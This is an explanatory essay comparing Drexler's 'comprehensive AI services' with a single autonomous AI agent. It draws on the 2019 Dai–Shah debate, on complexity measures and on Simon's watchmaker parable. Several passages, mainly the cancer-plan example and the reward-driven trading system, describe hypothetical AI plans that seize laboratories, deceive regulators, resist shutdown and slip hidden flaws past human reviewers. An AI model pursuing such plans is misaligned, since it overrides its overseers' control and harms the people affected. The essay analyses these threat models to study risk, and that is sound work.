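# Is a single autonomous AI agent harder to build than a system of AI services?

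## Services, agents and the question between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Much of the early writing on AI risk described it as an agent, a single artificial mind that acts in the world to reach its own goals and rewrites itself to get better at reaching them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a large collection of separate AI systems, each doing a limited job, could supply the same abilities. He also argued that combining them into one autonomous agent would add complexity and make alignment harder, where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that someone could make an agent with little extra work by connecting a system that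 makes plans to a system that carries them out.

Drexler and Dai did not mean quite the same thing by "agent", so the terms need some care before the arguments do.

### AI services

An AI service is an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Its client may be a person or another program. Drexler's favourite example is translation, in which a system takes text in one language and returns text in another. Almost unlimited knowledge can help with this task, since a good translator needs to know chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook and a lot about human motives to translate novels. A superhuman translator would therefore understand a great deal about the world without doing anything in it except translate. Drexler adds that training for quality and efficiency also discourages the system from doing anything else, because any computation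 not used for the translation is waste.

Drexler could point to a modest version that already existed. Google researchers had trained one network to translate 12 language pairs. It had no more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) than a network for a single pair, yet its translations came reasonably close to those of the best single-pair systems. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside the network whatever language they were in, so it seems to have learned something like meaning, even though it only translated. Drexler calls it an open question how many other tasks are like this.

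A service can also be an agent. In a talk with the same title as the report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as goal-directed and if it plans and interacts with the world. A self-driving car meets these criteria, but it is also a service because it takes a passenger to a destination and the task ends there. Drexler objects only to one particular kind of agent.

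The definition of a service is broad. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) worried that a fuzzy notion of "service" had replaced the fuzzy notion of AGI, and that the new notion might stop making sense for much more powerful technology. His worry is reasonable, because the definition covers both a program that labels photographs and one that spends an afternoon drawing up a country's military strategy for the next thirty years.

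### The unitary agent

Drexler argues against the unitary agent, which he calls an "AGI agent". This is a single autonomous system that has all the abilities itself and pursues its own long-term goals. In the classic version, the means of developing new abilities are also part of the agent, so it improves itself.

Theorists usually model such an agent as an expected-utility maximiser. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. For each action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total:

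EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

If an on-time parcel is worth 10 and a late one is worth 4, a road with an even chance of each has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. That is better than a road on which the parcel is certain to be late, which has a value of 4.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler points out that these conditions are easy to meet, so the theorem does not show that every sufficiently clever AI must be a dangerous maximiser. A system that never acts meets them, and so does a system that acts only once, because a single choice cannot conflict with any other. A translator could count as maximising the quality of the sentence it is translating. The unitary agent differs because its utility function ranges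 over the state of the world into the indefinite future. A system made up of maximisers also need not maximise anything as a whole. For example, one service may propose designs while another tries to find fault with them, each maximising its own score.

Long-range goals matter because they lead to instrumental goals, which are aims such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown that help with almost any long-term goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), listed preserving oneself, keeping one's goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Drexler recalls an example from a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in about 1990, in which a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

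Drexler reads Bostrom's argument as resting on a condition, that the agent's final goals concern the future. A translation program with no goal beyond the present sentence has no use for more computers next year. Minsky's example shows how easily the bound goes missing, though. Chess is about as narrow a subject as there is, but "the best possible game" puts no limit on the effort. Ask instead for the best move that one computer can find in three minutes, and most of the reason to seize other machines disappears. (Perhaps not all of it, if the program could get hold of them within the three minutes.)

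### Five properties that travel under one word

The unitary agent combines generality, autonomy, open-ended goals, integration and self-modification. Humans have all five, which is probably why people use one word for the combination. Drexler blames this on a habit of reasoning from biology. Organisms must act in the world and change themselves to survive, but engineers can build systems that do neither.

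Existing or easily imagined software has some of the five properties and lacks the rest. A general model, meaning one large model trained on broad data and then used or adapted for many tasks, can answer a question about contract law and then one about plumbing. If it waits for a person after each answer, it is general but has hardly any autonomy. A self-driving car has autonomy on the road, but it only drives, and its goal ends when it arrives. It need not modify itself either, because its makers can pool data from the whole fleet and send out a tested upgrade. A spam filter that adjusts its own weights whenever its owner marks a message does modify itself in a small way, and nobody worries about it. An advisory program could have an open-ended goal without autonomy if it ranked a company's options by their effect on shareholder value for all time and left every action to the directors.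 Google's translation network had only one of the five properties. Training had integrated it tightly, but it was narrow, had no goal past the current sentence, did nothing until someone gave it text, and did not alter itself in use.

Later attempts to classify AI agents also treat these properties separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents on autonomy, generality, efficacy (how directly the agent can affect its environment) and goal complexity. Goal complexity is distinct from open-endedness. Winning a large lawsuit takes hundreds of subgoals but eventually finishes, while "keep this account growing" is a simple goal that never ends. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call on, notes that autonomy depends on how people configure the system rather than on which tools it has. For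 example, developers can set up a coding agent to work through many steps from a single prompt.

The properties could still occur together in very capable systems. Ngo thinks it makes sense to start by expecting AI to resemble the only general intelligence anyone has seen, which is a species of agentlike individuals with open-ended goals. He thinks this makes particular sense if AI progress comes more from semi-random search with a lot of computing power, as evolution's did, than from principled design.

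### How a set of services can be general

A translation service cannot prove theorems, and however many services there are, someone will want one that does not exist. Drexler's answer is that making a new service is itself a task, so a service can do it. He calls the result comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a growing set of services, including one that makes new services, that can together do any task. In the 2018 talk, he said that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the role that "general" plays in AGI.

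If a museum wants software that identifies beetles from photographs and none exists, the system first looks for a similar service. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as points in a space of many dimensions, with similar ones close together, so that the system can find a suitable service by searching for near neighbours. The online retailer Alibaba was already recommending products this way across billions of items and customers. If the nearest service identifies butterflies, a development service can retrain it on beetles. If there is nothing nearby, broader development services choose a network design, assemble data, and train, test and deploy a new service. The museum then waits longer and somebody has to pay for the computing, but the beetle service is added to the existing services, and the next museum can use it immediately.

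Development services must themselves be developed, which other development services can do. Drexler describes this regress as "loopy, not infinite". In this model, the loop could also let AI speed up its own progress, because one system can build or improve another without any system having to rewrite itself.

If one service can make any service, the set of services is general almost by definition. It is harder to say what that one service would have to be like. Drexler expects it to break down into bounded jobs, such as interpreting the request, proposing designs, training and testing. Ngo doubts that this would be competitive, because people reuse most of the same mental faculties across most tasks and learn new tasks quickly, and a single entity that could do the same would avoid all the retraining. He thinks such an entity would no longer be a service and would look like the AGI that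 people were originally worried about.

### Connecting parts and training them together

Integration means joining abilities so that they work as one system, and engineers can do it in two very different ways. One is to connect finished parts. For example, to translate spoken Greek into spoken English, a speech recogniser can pass text to a translator, which passes its translation to a voice synthesiser. Anyone who knows the languages can read the text that passes between the parts, and engineers can test or replace each part separately. But when the recogniser gets a word wrong, the translator translates the mistake, and nothing in the system corrects either error.

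Alternatively, engineers can use end-to-end training, which adjusts the whole system at once to improve its final result, in this case English speech translated from Greek speech. The system may then learn to preserve a speaker's tone, or its uncertainty between two similar words, both of which a plain transcript leaves out. But the intermediate steps become long lists of numbers that no one designed and are hard to interpret.

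Some designs mix the two approaches. Drexler himself imagines training services jointly so that one service's requests match what another offers. Ngo objects to any rule that people must specify the modules and their interfaces, or even understand them. He thinks such a rule would be very uncompetitive, and he noted in 2019 that end-to-end training was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks.

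### The dispute of 2019 and its three questions

An earlier version of this argument was about "tool AI". In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) proposed that a very capable AI could work like Google Maps, calculating the best action and displaying it for a person to consider, whereas an agent would execute it. Bostrom replied in *Superintelligence* that a tool with a powerful enough internal search could find solutions its users never intended, and might even search in agent-like ways.

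Drexler circulated his documents among AI safety researchers from December 2016 and published them as a report in January 2019. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote a summary that month, arguing that one integrated system would do better than a set of services at most tasks once people could build it. Dai questioned Shah in the discussion that followed, where the plan maker and plan executor came up. Dai was thinking of an agent made by connecting the two. Shah took Drexler's agent to be a system trained as a whole to pursue a single long-term goal, so he could accept that connecting them was easy and still deny that it produced such an agent. Ngo objected that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and that weak ones are hard to combine into anything that competes with a unified agent.

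A single agent could be harder to build, harder to align, or later to arrive than a system of services, and these are separate questions. The difficulty of building it depends on the starting point. An agent that must contain all the services' capabilities, and also be integrated and autonomous, can hardly be simpler than the services. If the services already exist, however, only the remaining work counts, and that could be large or trivial. The difficulty of aligning the agent has no fixed connection to the effort of building it, since people can quickly build things they cannot control. Drexler thinks the agent would arrive later, but also that advanced services would lower the barriers to building one, so in his view it would be comparatively easy to build by then. Ngo agrees that services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman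 AGI exists, but still expects unified agents to overtake the services in the end.

The bad combination is an agent that is easy to build and hard to align, because little except a lack of interest would then keep people from building it. Drexler argues that the practical incentives to build one are surprisingly weak, but he thinks someone will probably do it anyway unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to see AGI made.

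## The argument that integration adds complexity

In section 13 of his report, Drexler argues that a unitary agent looks simple only because people draw it as a box and leave the inside blank. Many people find one agent a simpler idea than a large collection of services, since there is only one thing to build.

The section is under three pages long, and Drexler does not lay it out as a formal argument. Together with what he writes elsewhere about the value of AGI agents and about how developers build structured systems, it comes to four premises:

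1. General ability and open-ended improvement need the same functions whether one agent or many services provide them.
2. A unitary agent must hold all of those functions inside one autonomous, self-modifying system.
3. Holding them there is an extra requirement, and meeting it takes extra work.
4. Services grow step by step out of ordinary research and development, while the agent needs conceptual breakthroughs.

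If the agent needs the same functions as the services and extra work besides, it is the more complex of the two. The claim about breakthroughs is a separate reason to think the agent harder to build, and it could be true even if integration cost nothing. (Section 13 also covers alignment, which is a separate question.)

### What is in the box

Drexler begins with self-improvement. Suppose an agent is bad at reading X-rays and tries to improve. Some part of it has to notice the errors, gather data, retrain, test, and check that nothing else has got worse, as a development service would. An AI company follows much the same steps when it develops a product. Drexler concludes that open-ended self-improvement must be functionally equivalent to fully automated AI research and development. He argues similarly that general ability must amount to a full range of services plus some means of coordinating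 them.

Some accounts of AGI assume a breakthrough in machine learning that makes all of this easy. Drexler answers that we may then assume the same breakthrough for services. If a new algorithm lets an agent learn radiology in an afternoon, a development service can use that algorithm to produce a radiology service just as quickly. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the agent wins by default, because it removes an advantage that theorists had given the agent without explanation.

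Drexler is right about what both systems must be able to do, but they may need different numbers of parts to do it. Someone who wants to multiply any two three-digit numbers could use a printed table with 810,000 entries, or could learn the products of single digits and a method for long multiplication. Both give the same answers. Similarly, one general ability to learn might replace a great many separate development services, as Ngo suspects, or it might not, if fields such as radiology and contract law have little in common.

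The equivalence also creates a problem for Drexler's own conclusion. A complete set of services has to include one that coordinates the others and gives clients a seamless interface to them. Drexler accepts this, and thinks the result could behave much as people had hoped an aligned AGI agent would. In an email to Shah, he added that whatever mechanisms integrate abilities inside an agent should work equally well for integrating services. But then anyone who has the services already has much of the integration. They would still have to make the system autonomous, give it long-term goals of its own and, in the classic version, let it modify itself.

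### The sentence that carries the claim

Drexler defines the unitary agent as holding everything inside one system, so the argument depends on whether putting everything there takes extra work.

In their 2019 discussion, Dai asked Shah where Drexler had argued that the agent would be harder to build than the services. Shah skimmed the table of contents and listed six places, warning that he might have included irrelevant ones and missed relevant ones. Dai found that most of them supported only the claim that the agent would not arrive before the services. He thought even section 13 mostly shows that the agent is not simpler, so the two could still be equally complex. He found one passage that goes further, where Drexler writes that general abilities "must be integrated into a single, autonomous, self-modifying agent". Dai asked why this integration should add more than negligible complexity.

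Dai was slightly ungenerous, because Drexler makes the claim in a second sentence too. In the summary at the head of section 13, Drexler writes that both designs have the same functional requirements, but that the agent makes them harder to meet by requiring everything to be internal to it. He gives no reason for the claim in either sentence, though. In his headings for the parts on self-improvement and general ability, he claims only that agent models "neither simplify nor explain" them. Dai's reading of the section therefore seems right.

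Still, an extra requirement sounds as if it must cost something. Let *S* be the set of all possible designs that provide the full range of functions, and let *A* be the designs in *S* that also put those functions inside one autonomous, self-modifying agent. Every design in *A* is also in *S*, so

min cost(*A*) ≥ min cost(*S*)

The simplest agent cannot be simpler than the simplest system of any kind with the same abilities. This follows logically, and it is what Dai granted with "not simpler". But the two can be equally simple. If the simplest system with all the required functions is an agent, then requiring an agent adds no complexity, just as requiring a roof doesn't raise the price of a house that would have one anyway.

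A second gap in the argument is that *S* contains every kind of design, not only systems of services. Services have their own requirements, since each must be bounded and Drexler wants components that developers can identify, test and reuse. The designs that meet these conditions form a set *B*, which lies inside *S*, as *A* does. Neither *A* nor *B* contains the other, so the inequality does not show which set contains the design that is easier to build. Drexler treats integration as a requirement on the agent alone, but one could equally treat separation as a requirement on the services alone, and which requirement adds more difficulty is an engineering question.

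### Four meanings of complexity

Whether integration adds complexity depends on what "complexity" means, and Drexler does not define the word. Chu (2008) argued in *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity* that a useful notion of complexity needs both a definite way of measuring it and a sound concept behind the measurement, and doubted that anyone would supply the sound concept soon. When comparing an agent with services, it helps to distinguish the number of parts and links in a system, the work of designing it, the length of its description, and the effort of testing it and predicting what it will do.

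A system of *n* services has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links between pairs, so 20 services have 190 and 40 services have 780. If a coordinator passes on all the messages instead, the system has one more part but needs only one link per service, which makes 20 links or 40. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) applies the same formula to programmers who must coordinate with one another. Four people need six times as much pairwise communication as two, which is one reason adding people to a software project can make it finish later.

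A common standard has a similar effect. The Model Context Protocol is a format for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. It was a response to what Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) calls an "M×N problem", in which many applications each need many integrations. If 10 AI applications each needed their own connector to each of 100 tools, developers would write 1,000 connectors. With a shared format they would write 110, one for each application and one for each tool.

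These savings are real, but they are little evidence that either an agent or a set of services is simpler. A coordinator removes 170 links partly by taking over their work, since it needs information on what each service can do and what form of input each one needs. An agent drawn as a single box counts as one part with no links, which is the illusion Drexler complains about. The box will have connections inside it too, possibly a great many, because a unitary agent need not have few. The comparison is fair only if one counts both systems at the same level of detail, and nobody knows quite what that level is for a trained network.

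Software engineers have decades of experience with design effort, and a good deal of it contradicts Drexler. Brooks estimated that a program written as a component of a larger system costs at least three times as much as the same program standing alone, because the programmer has to make every input and output fit a precisely defined interface, stay within a fixed budget of memory and computer time, and test the program with the other components. Fowler (2015), in *Microservice Premium*, made a similar complaint about microservices, where developers build an application from small separate services instead of as a single program, or "monolith". Splitting a program up creates new problems with deployment, monitoring, handling failures and keeping data consistent, and Fowler advised developers not to consider it unless the system was too complex to manage as a monolith. Sam Newman, in O'Reilly's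 *Just Enough Microservices*, adds that a change affecting two services takes more work than the same change inside one.

Engineers at Amazon's Prime Video built a tool for monitoring audio and video out of distributed services, then moved it into a single program. Virtualization Review (2023) reported that the move cut their infrastructure costs by more than 90%. But the software architect Adrian Cockcroft pointed out that the first version had been quick to build, which was why the team used separate services while it was still exploring. The separate services therefore took less work to build but were more expensive to run, and the work of building is more relevant to whether an agent is harder to build.

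None of this software is a unitary agent. A monolith has no goals, and Fowler wants programmers to divide it into tidy modules. The evidence is about separating software into services, so it doesn't show how difficult autonomy is to build. Fowler's main reason for splitting up a system is its size, and a set of services that could do any task would be larger than anything he had in mind. Still, the evidence shows that integrating parts is not always harder than keeping them separate.

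Drexler also argues that developers in practice start with parts and combine them, whereas people who start from the idea of a unitary system imagine structure as something to impose by dividing it. A self-driving car with a conversational interface, for instance, would contain separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpretation. This was a fair description of much AI research in 2019, though Drexler gave some ground in 2023, after large general models had arrived. Fowler's *Monolith First* (2015) describes the opposite order in ordinary software. Almost all the successful microservice systems he had heard of began as monoliths that grew too big, and almost all those built as services from scratch ended up in serious trouble. He wrote that even experienced architects have great difficulty drawing the boundaries at the start. He admitted that he had few anecdotes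 to go on, and six days later his own website published a reply, *Don't start with a monolith* (2015). What counts as extra work seems to depend on whether a developer already has good components to join or one large program to take apart.

Measuring complexity by length of description gives another comparison. Gell-Mann and Lloyd define the "effective complexity" of a thing as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities, leaving out whatever is random or incidental. A big system can have a short description if its parts repeat. For example, Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a grid of 64 letters in 35 symbols by naming the blocks that recur in it.

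Simon also distinguished describing a thing's state, as a blueprint does, from describing the process that produces it, as a recipe does. A circle can be described as the set of points at equal distance from a centre, or as what one gets by turning a compass. The blueprint of a large trained network is a list of its weights, which may run to billions of numbers. Its recipe consists of the network design, the training program and the data. One recipe for a general system might well be shorter than twenty recipes for twenty services, even if the resulting network is larger than any of theirs. The recipe is the better measure of how hard an agent is to make, though it is not much use for predicting what the agent will do.

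### Rooms with thick walls

Drexler's case is strongest on testing and prediction. Simon roughly defined a complex system as many parts that interact in a way that is not simple, so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily infer how the whole will behave. Brooks warned that the number of cases to test grows combinatorially, because components that work on their own can fail in combination. If 20 services each have two versions, there are 2^20 possible combinations, or more than a million.

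Testers can get by without trying them all if the system is what Simon calls nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts interact weakly with each other compared with the interactions inside each part. He imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room settles at nearly one temperature within several hours, but the whole building takes days to even out. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it is affected only by the average temperatures of the other rooms, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the long-run changes.

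If services are largely independent, a tester can check the translator without knowing how the route planner works. Drexler expects many abilities to be separable in this way. He wrote to Shah that direct links between subjects such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek are probably sparse, and that this sparseness comes from the tasks themselves. Shah suspected that it comes from the limits of human minds, which can only handle problems in separate pieces. Simon had left a similar question open. He thought evolution would tend to produce hierarchies, or systems whose subsystems have their own subsystems, but he allowed that the world may look hierarchical partly because people fail to notice the parts that are not.

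If Drexler is right about the tasks, a well-designed set of services will have strong boundaries between its parts, and its builders will know where those boundaries are. An agent trained as a whole might develop similar boundaries, but its builders would have to test for them. In this sense the unitary agent is probably more complex. However, testing adds work only for builders who do it, which is a problem for Drexler's argument. A builder who wants an agent quickly and does not much care how it behaves can skip most of it.

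### The two watchmakers

The same 1962 paper contains a parable that makes a strong case for building from stable parts. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make fine watches of about 1,000 parts each. Tempus adds the parts one at a time, and if he puts an unfinished watch down to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora makes subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of those into a watch. When the telephone rings, he loses only the subassembly he is working on. Both men's watches are popular, so customers call often, and Tempus eventually loses his shop while Hora prospers.

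Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus needs 1,000 additions in a row without one, and his chance of managing it is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Hora needs only ten in a row, and his chance is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but an interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about five. Simon multiplies the three ratios to find how much longer Tempus takes:

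1/111 × 100/5 × 0.99^10 / 0.99^1000 ≈ 4,000

This shortcut leaves out the work in successful attempts. The expected number of additions needed to complete *n* in a row without interruption is (0.99^−*n* − 1)/0.01. That comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora over all 111 assemblies, so the true ratio is nearer 2,000, which is still enough to ruin Tempus.

Simon says that Hora's watches are no less complex than those of Tempus. The parable is about the effort of assembly, and it shows that this can differ greatly between two products that are equally complex once finished. If neither watchmaker is interrupted, Hora makes 1,110 additions per watch and Tempus makes 1,000. Tempus is faster as long as interruptions are rarer than about one in every 5,000 additions. Stable parts are worth having when work is likely to go wrong halfway, as it usually is when people write software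 by hand. A programmer who has got a speech recogniser working can start on the translator without losing the work already done.

Trained networks fit the parable less well. Each training step slightly changes a great many weights, rather than installing them one by one, and developers save copies along the way so they can go back to the last one if a computer fails. A half-trained network is therefore already a stable intermediate form, even if none of its pieces does a recognisable job.

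Another of Simon's examples is closer to how AI systems are trained. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he will need only about 500, because the clicks let him keep partial progress, as subassemblies do for Hora. Training provides something like a click for every weight by calculating which direction of change would reduce the error. The comparison is loose, since the best setting for one weight depends on the others, but this feedback does let developers train a large system without first dividing it into parts with separate jobs. Drexler grants that in systems trained end to end, the components and what they learn do not correspond to distinct tasks.

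Developers may face something like Tempus's problem later, when they want to change one ability of a finished network and find that retraining disturbs the others. This is a reason to prefer Hora's method of building from separate parts for ease of maintenance, but it gives little reason to think that a single agent can't be built without it.

### Step by step, or by breakthrough

Drexler's remaining claim is that services come out of the gradual automation of research and development, using methods developers already use. For example, a program that chooses good network designs is useful as soon as it works, even if people still do everything else. AGI, by contrast, "calls for conceptual breakthroughs", first to build it and then to use it safely. Drexler supports this by saying that AGI is "widely regarded" as needing them, but he does not say which concept is missing.

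The claim also fits poorly with Drexler's starting point, that an agent and a full set of services need the same functions. If they do, the services need any breakthrough in general learning or automated research as much as the agent does. Drexler himself says that theorists may assume the same breakthrough for both. Only the need for a discovery about something specific to the agent, such as its autonomy or long-term goals, could delay the agent alone. So the claim about breakthroughs depends on the same unexplained step as the claim about integration.

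Dai asked Shah why the agent's breakthrough should come later than the others that comprehensive services would require. Shah's best candidate for this later breakthrough was planning over very long periods. The techniques of the time produced systems that optimised over a limited period, and he thought it quite unclear how to use them to build a long-range planner. He shared what he took to be Drexler's intuition that this problem is hard in some more fundamental way than the rest, but said he did not really know why he had it. Even if the intuition is correct, it does not clearly favour services, because Drexler's model includes long-term strategic planning among the things services can do. Somebody would have to solve the problem before the set of services was complete, whether or not anyone built an agent.

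## The reply that a plan maker and a plan executor are enough

If long-range planning is one of the services, someone who wants an agent can build one by connecting the planning service to something that carries out its plans. Wei Dai made this reply in the 2019 discussion, using an example that Rohin Shah had brought up for the opposite purpose.

In Shah's example, a plan maker takes a goal and a situation and returns a plan, and a plan executor carries out the plan's next step. He meant the example to show that people could connect powerful services without getting a dangerous agent.

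### An example that changed sides

Dai had asked why nobody would build an agent out of services, or use services to help design one, as soon as they could. Shah first gave the answer he expected from Drexler, that the services could already do anything the agent could, so people would have little reason to build one. Dai thought some people would obviously want to build an agent quickly, however good the services were, if doing so might let them take over the world.

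Shah next argued that each service has a bounded job. If someone connects several of them, he asked, "Where did the long term optimization come from?" His example has two services. The plan maker thinks for an hour about some long task and returns a plan, and the executor takes the unfinished plan and does the next step. He thought the pair would be generally intelligent but would have no instrumental goals.

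It helps to write the arrangement out. With *g* for the goal, *s* for the situation, π for the plan and *a* for the next action,

π = P(*g*, *s*)

*a* = E(π, *s*)

A short program calls the plan maker P, calls the executor E until the plan runs out, and calls P again whenever something unexpected happens. Every call ends on time, but the program can make any number of them. A program that calls P every hour makes 8,760 calls in a year. Even a single call can produce a plan that reaches far ahead, much as a person can plan for retirement in an afternoon, because the one-hour limit applies to P's running time, not to the period the plan covers.

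### The cancer plan

Dai's counterexample targeted this gap. He asked Shah to imagine giving the plan maker the goal of curing cancer, and asked why a limit on its thinking time should prevent it from returning a plan that involves human extinction, with steps for deceiving the people who might stop it. Someone who read the plan could reject it, but Dai was thinking of a builder in a hurry, who strips out whatever makes the plans suitable for human readers and optimises the planner to write for a machine.

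A made-up example shows how instrumental goals enter the plan. Suppose the plan maker scores each plan by the chance that it leads to a cure within thirty years. A plan that uses one existing laboratory scores 10%, and one that first takes control of a hundred more scores 30%. Adding steps to hide the scheme from regulators raises the score to 35%, and adding steps to keep the executor running when someone tries to switch it off raises it to 40%. The plan maker returns this last plan because it has the highest score. The executor then carries it out one step at a time, so the pair will take over laboratories and resist shutdown, even though the executor has no long-term goal and the plan maker, whose work ends within the hour, gains nothing from the laboratories.

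Drexler had discussed cancer research in his report, starting with what could go wrong if people gave the whole job to a superintelligent system: it could steal resources, spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnap test subjects. He answers that nobody needs to hand over the whole job. Biomedical research consists of very different tasks, regulators and hospitals already oversee many of them, and he finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of it as one task for a generic system to learn. Another participant in the 2019 discussion used this against Dai, pointing out that "cure cancer" is broader than any goal Drexler would consider safe to give to software.

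That is probably the right reading of Drexler, but it means the system's safety now depends on the user making a narrow request, not on the planner being a bounded service. Drexler says that if safety need not slow development much, unsafe development "is best viewed as a bad-actor risk". Dai's hurried builder would be one of those bad actors, or at least a careless one.

Drexler also proposes a technical remedy for one kind of manipulation. Developers could train an adviser to maximise the expected result *given that the client follows the advice*. This quantity does not depend on how likely the client is to follow the advice, so the adviser gains nothing by flattering or frightening the client into agreement. That seems correct, and useful when a person makes the decision, but an automatic executor doesn't need to be persuaded. The remedy also doesn't address deception of anyone else, such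 as a regulator, because that deception can still improve the expected result of a plan that is carried out.

### "One level up"

Shah then conceded to Dai that he had "definitely said the wrong thing". He now thought the instrumental goals were still there but "one level up", belonging to the plan rather than to the service that wrote it.

He felt that this made them easier to deal with, and though he admitted that he could not really say why, he offered some possible reasons. The trouble arises only if someone tells the plan maker to maximise an outcome, and it should be easier to ask a planning service for a pragmatic reading of a request than to build such a reading into an agent's own goals. People can also inspect a plan more easily than the inside of a network, so a bad plan should be easier to notice and fix. If the precautions take little effort, they might become normal practice,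 and a builder would gain little by removing them. Dai asked whether it would be fair to call this an important crux that Drexler had failed to argue for convincingly. Shah agreed that it was an important crux, and that the arguments were not strong enough for everyone to accept Drexler's position.

In the final version of his proposal, Dai asked why someone couldn't connect a plan maker to a plan executor, and connect that to the internet so that it could use other services as needed. Shah thought Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent, and gave several differences between the two.

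Shah assumed that Drexler's agent was trained as a whole for a single long-term goal. Nobody has trained the plan maker and the executor together in that way, and different teams may have trained them for quite different jobs.

The pair's goal also depends on the request. Someone can ask for a cure for cancer today and a railway timetable tomorrow, whereas a unitary agent would resist having its goal changed. This is an advantage between plans, but less clearly so while the executor is carrying one out, because a plan that includes steps for keeping the executor running could also include steps for ignoring new requests.

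Finally, people can look at the plan and check it with another model that predicts whether people would approve. Shah thought the second check would be much harder with unitary agents, because only another unitary agent could supervise the first. An agent whose goal was to predict human approval as accurately as possible might manipulate people into becoming more predictable, whereas an approval-predicting service would not search for ways to do that.

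All three differences are reasons to think the pair is easier to make safe, but not that it is harder to build. Skipping joint training presumably saves work. Shah himself said the differences did not clearly solve any major problem.

### Whether the pair is an agent

How the pair scores on the five properties of a unitary agent depends on how people set it up.

| Property | Shah's pair, with a person approving plans | The pair with internet access and nobody approving plans |
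|---|---|---|
| Generality | As broad as the plan maker | Broader, because it can use other services |
| Autonomy | Low | High |
| Open-ended goals | Only if the request is open-ended | Only if the request is open-ended |
| Integration | Connected, without joint training | Connected, without joint training |
| Self-modification | None | None, unless a plan includes getting a better plan maker |

Given an open-ended request such as "keep this account growing", an unsupervised plan maker and plan executor together have generality, autonomy and open-ended goals, but they are integrated only in the weaker sense. Self-modification is optional, and could be as simple as a step in the plan that requests a retrained plan maker from a development service and replaces the current one with it.

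Whether a plan maker and a plan executor together make an agent depends on the definition. The combination easily meets the loose one in Drexler's 2018 talk, since it is goal-directed, makes plans and interacts with the world. It is not a unitary agent, which must have all the abilities itself. Dai seems to have counted a system as an agent if it would pursue long-term goals in the world and be dangerous in the familiar ways, and by that standard the combination is one. Shah recognised that he and Dai were using the word differently.

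Neither definition is wrong, but each creates a problem for Drexler's argument. Under the strict definition, he may well be right that an agent takes more work to build than a system of services, but his conclusion leaves out a system that could do most of what people fear from agents. Under the loose definition, his conclusion covers that system, but the claim that an agent takes more work looks false for anyone who already has a good plan maker.

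Drexler describes a system very close to Dai's. It is driven by reinforcement learning (training by reward), can read from and write to the internet, and has access to the AI services of its day. Its objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. Drexler calls the example "unpleasantly realistic". Its goal comes from reward, while the goal in Dai's system comes from a written request, but both systems consist of a goal, an internet connection and other people's services. Elsewhere Drexler says there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents.

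### When nobody can check the plan

The readable plan would help more in practice than the other differences Shah named, but only if somebody reads it and can tell what is wrong with it.

A plan can be too long for a person to review. If a plan has 10,000 steps and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, reading it once takes 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. A plan maker that revises its plan every hour will have replaced it hundreds of times by then. The reviewer could read a summary instead, but would then have to trust whatever wrote it.

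A short plan can be a problem too, because someone can understand every word of it and still not know why it works. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a paraphrased conversation between the blogger Raemon and the alignment researcher John Wentworth about asking an AI for plans. One commenter imagined asking for the most reliable way to beat a chess grandmaster. The AI's plan is to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The question looks like small talk, but the grandmaster had an affair in Madrid, realises that his opponent knows, and loses as gracefully as he can.

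Wentworth thinks that most possible plans fail, that most of those that would work involve acquiring power, and that most ways of acquiring power are bad for people. Acceptable plans would then be much rarer than people expect when they imagine asking for a hundred plans to cure cancer and finding that half are reasonable. Suppose that only one in 1,000 workable plans is acceptable, and that a reviewer passes every good plan and catches 99% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 workable plans, the reviewer would pass the good one and about ten bad ones, so about nine in ten of the plans that pass would be bad.

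This calculation assumes that the plan maker is equally likely to choose any plan that would work. A planner trained on what people have done and approved of might not choose that way, and Shah was more or less relying on this when he suggested asking for pragmatic interpretations. Raemon worries that training a system to produce plans that *seem* reasonable may also produce plans with well-hidden faults. Both effects are plausible, and we can't tell from the argument which is larger.

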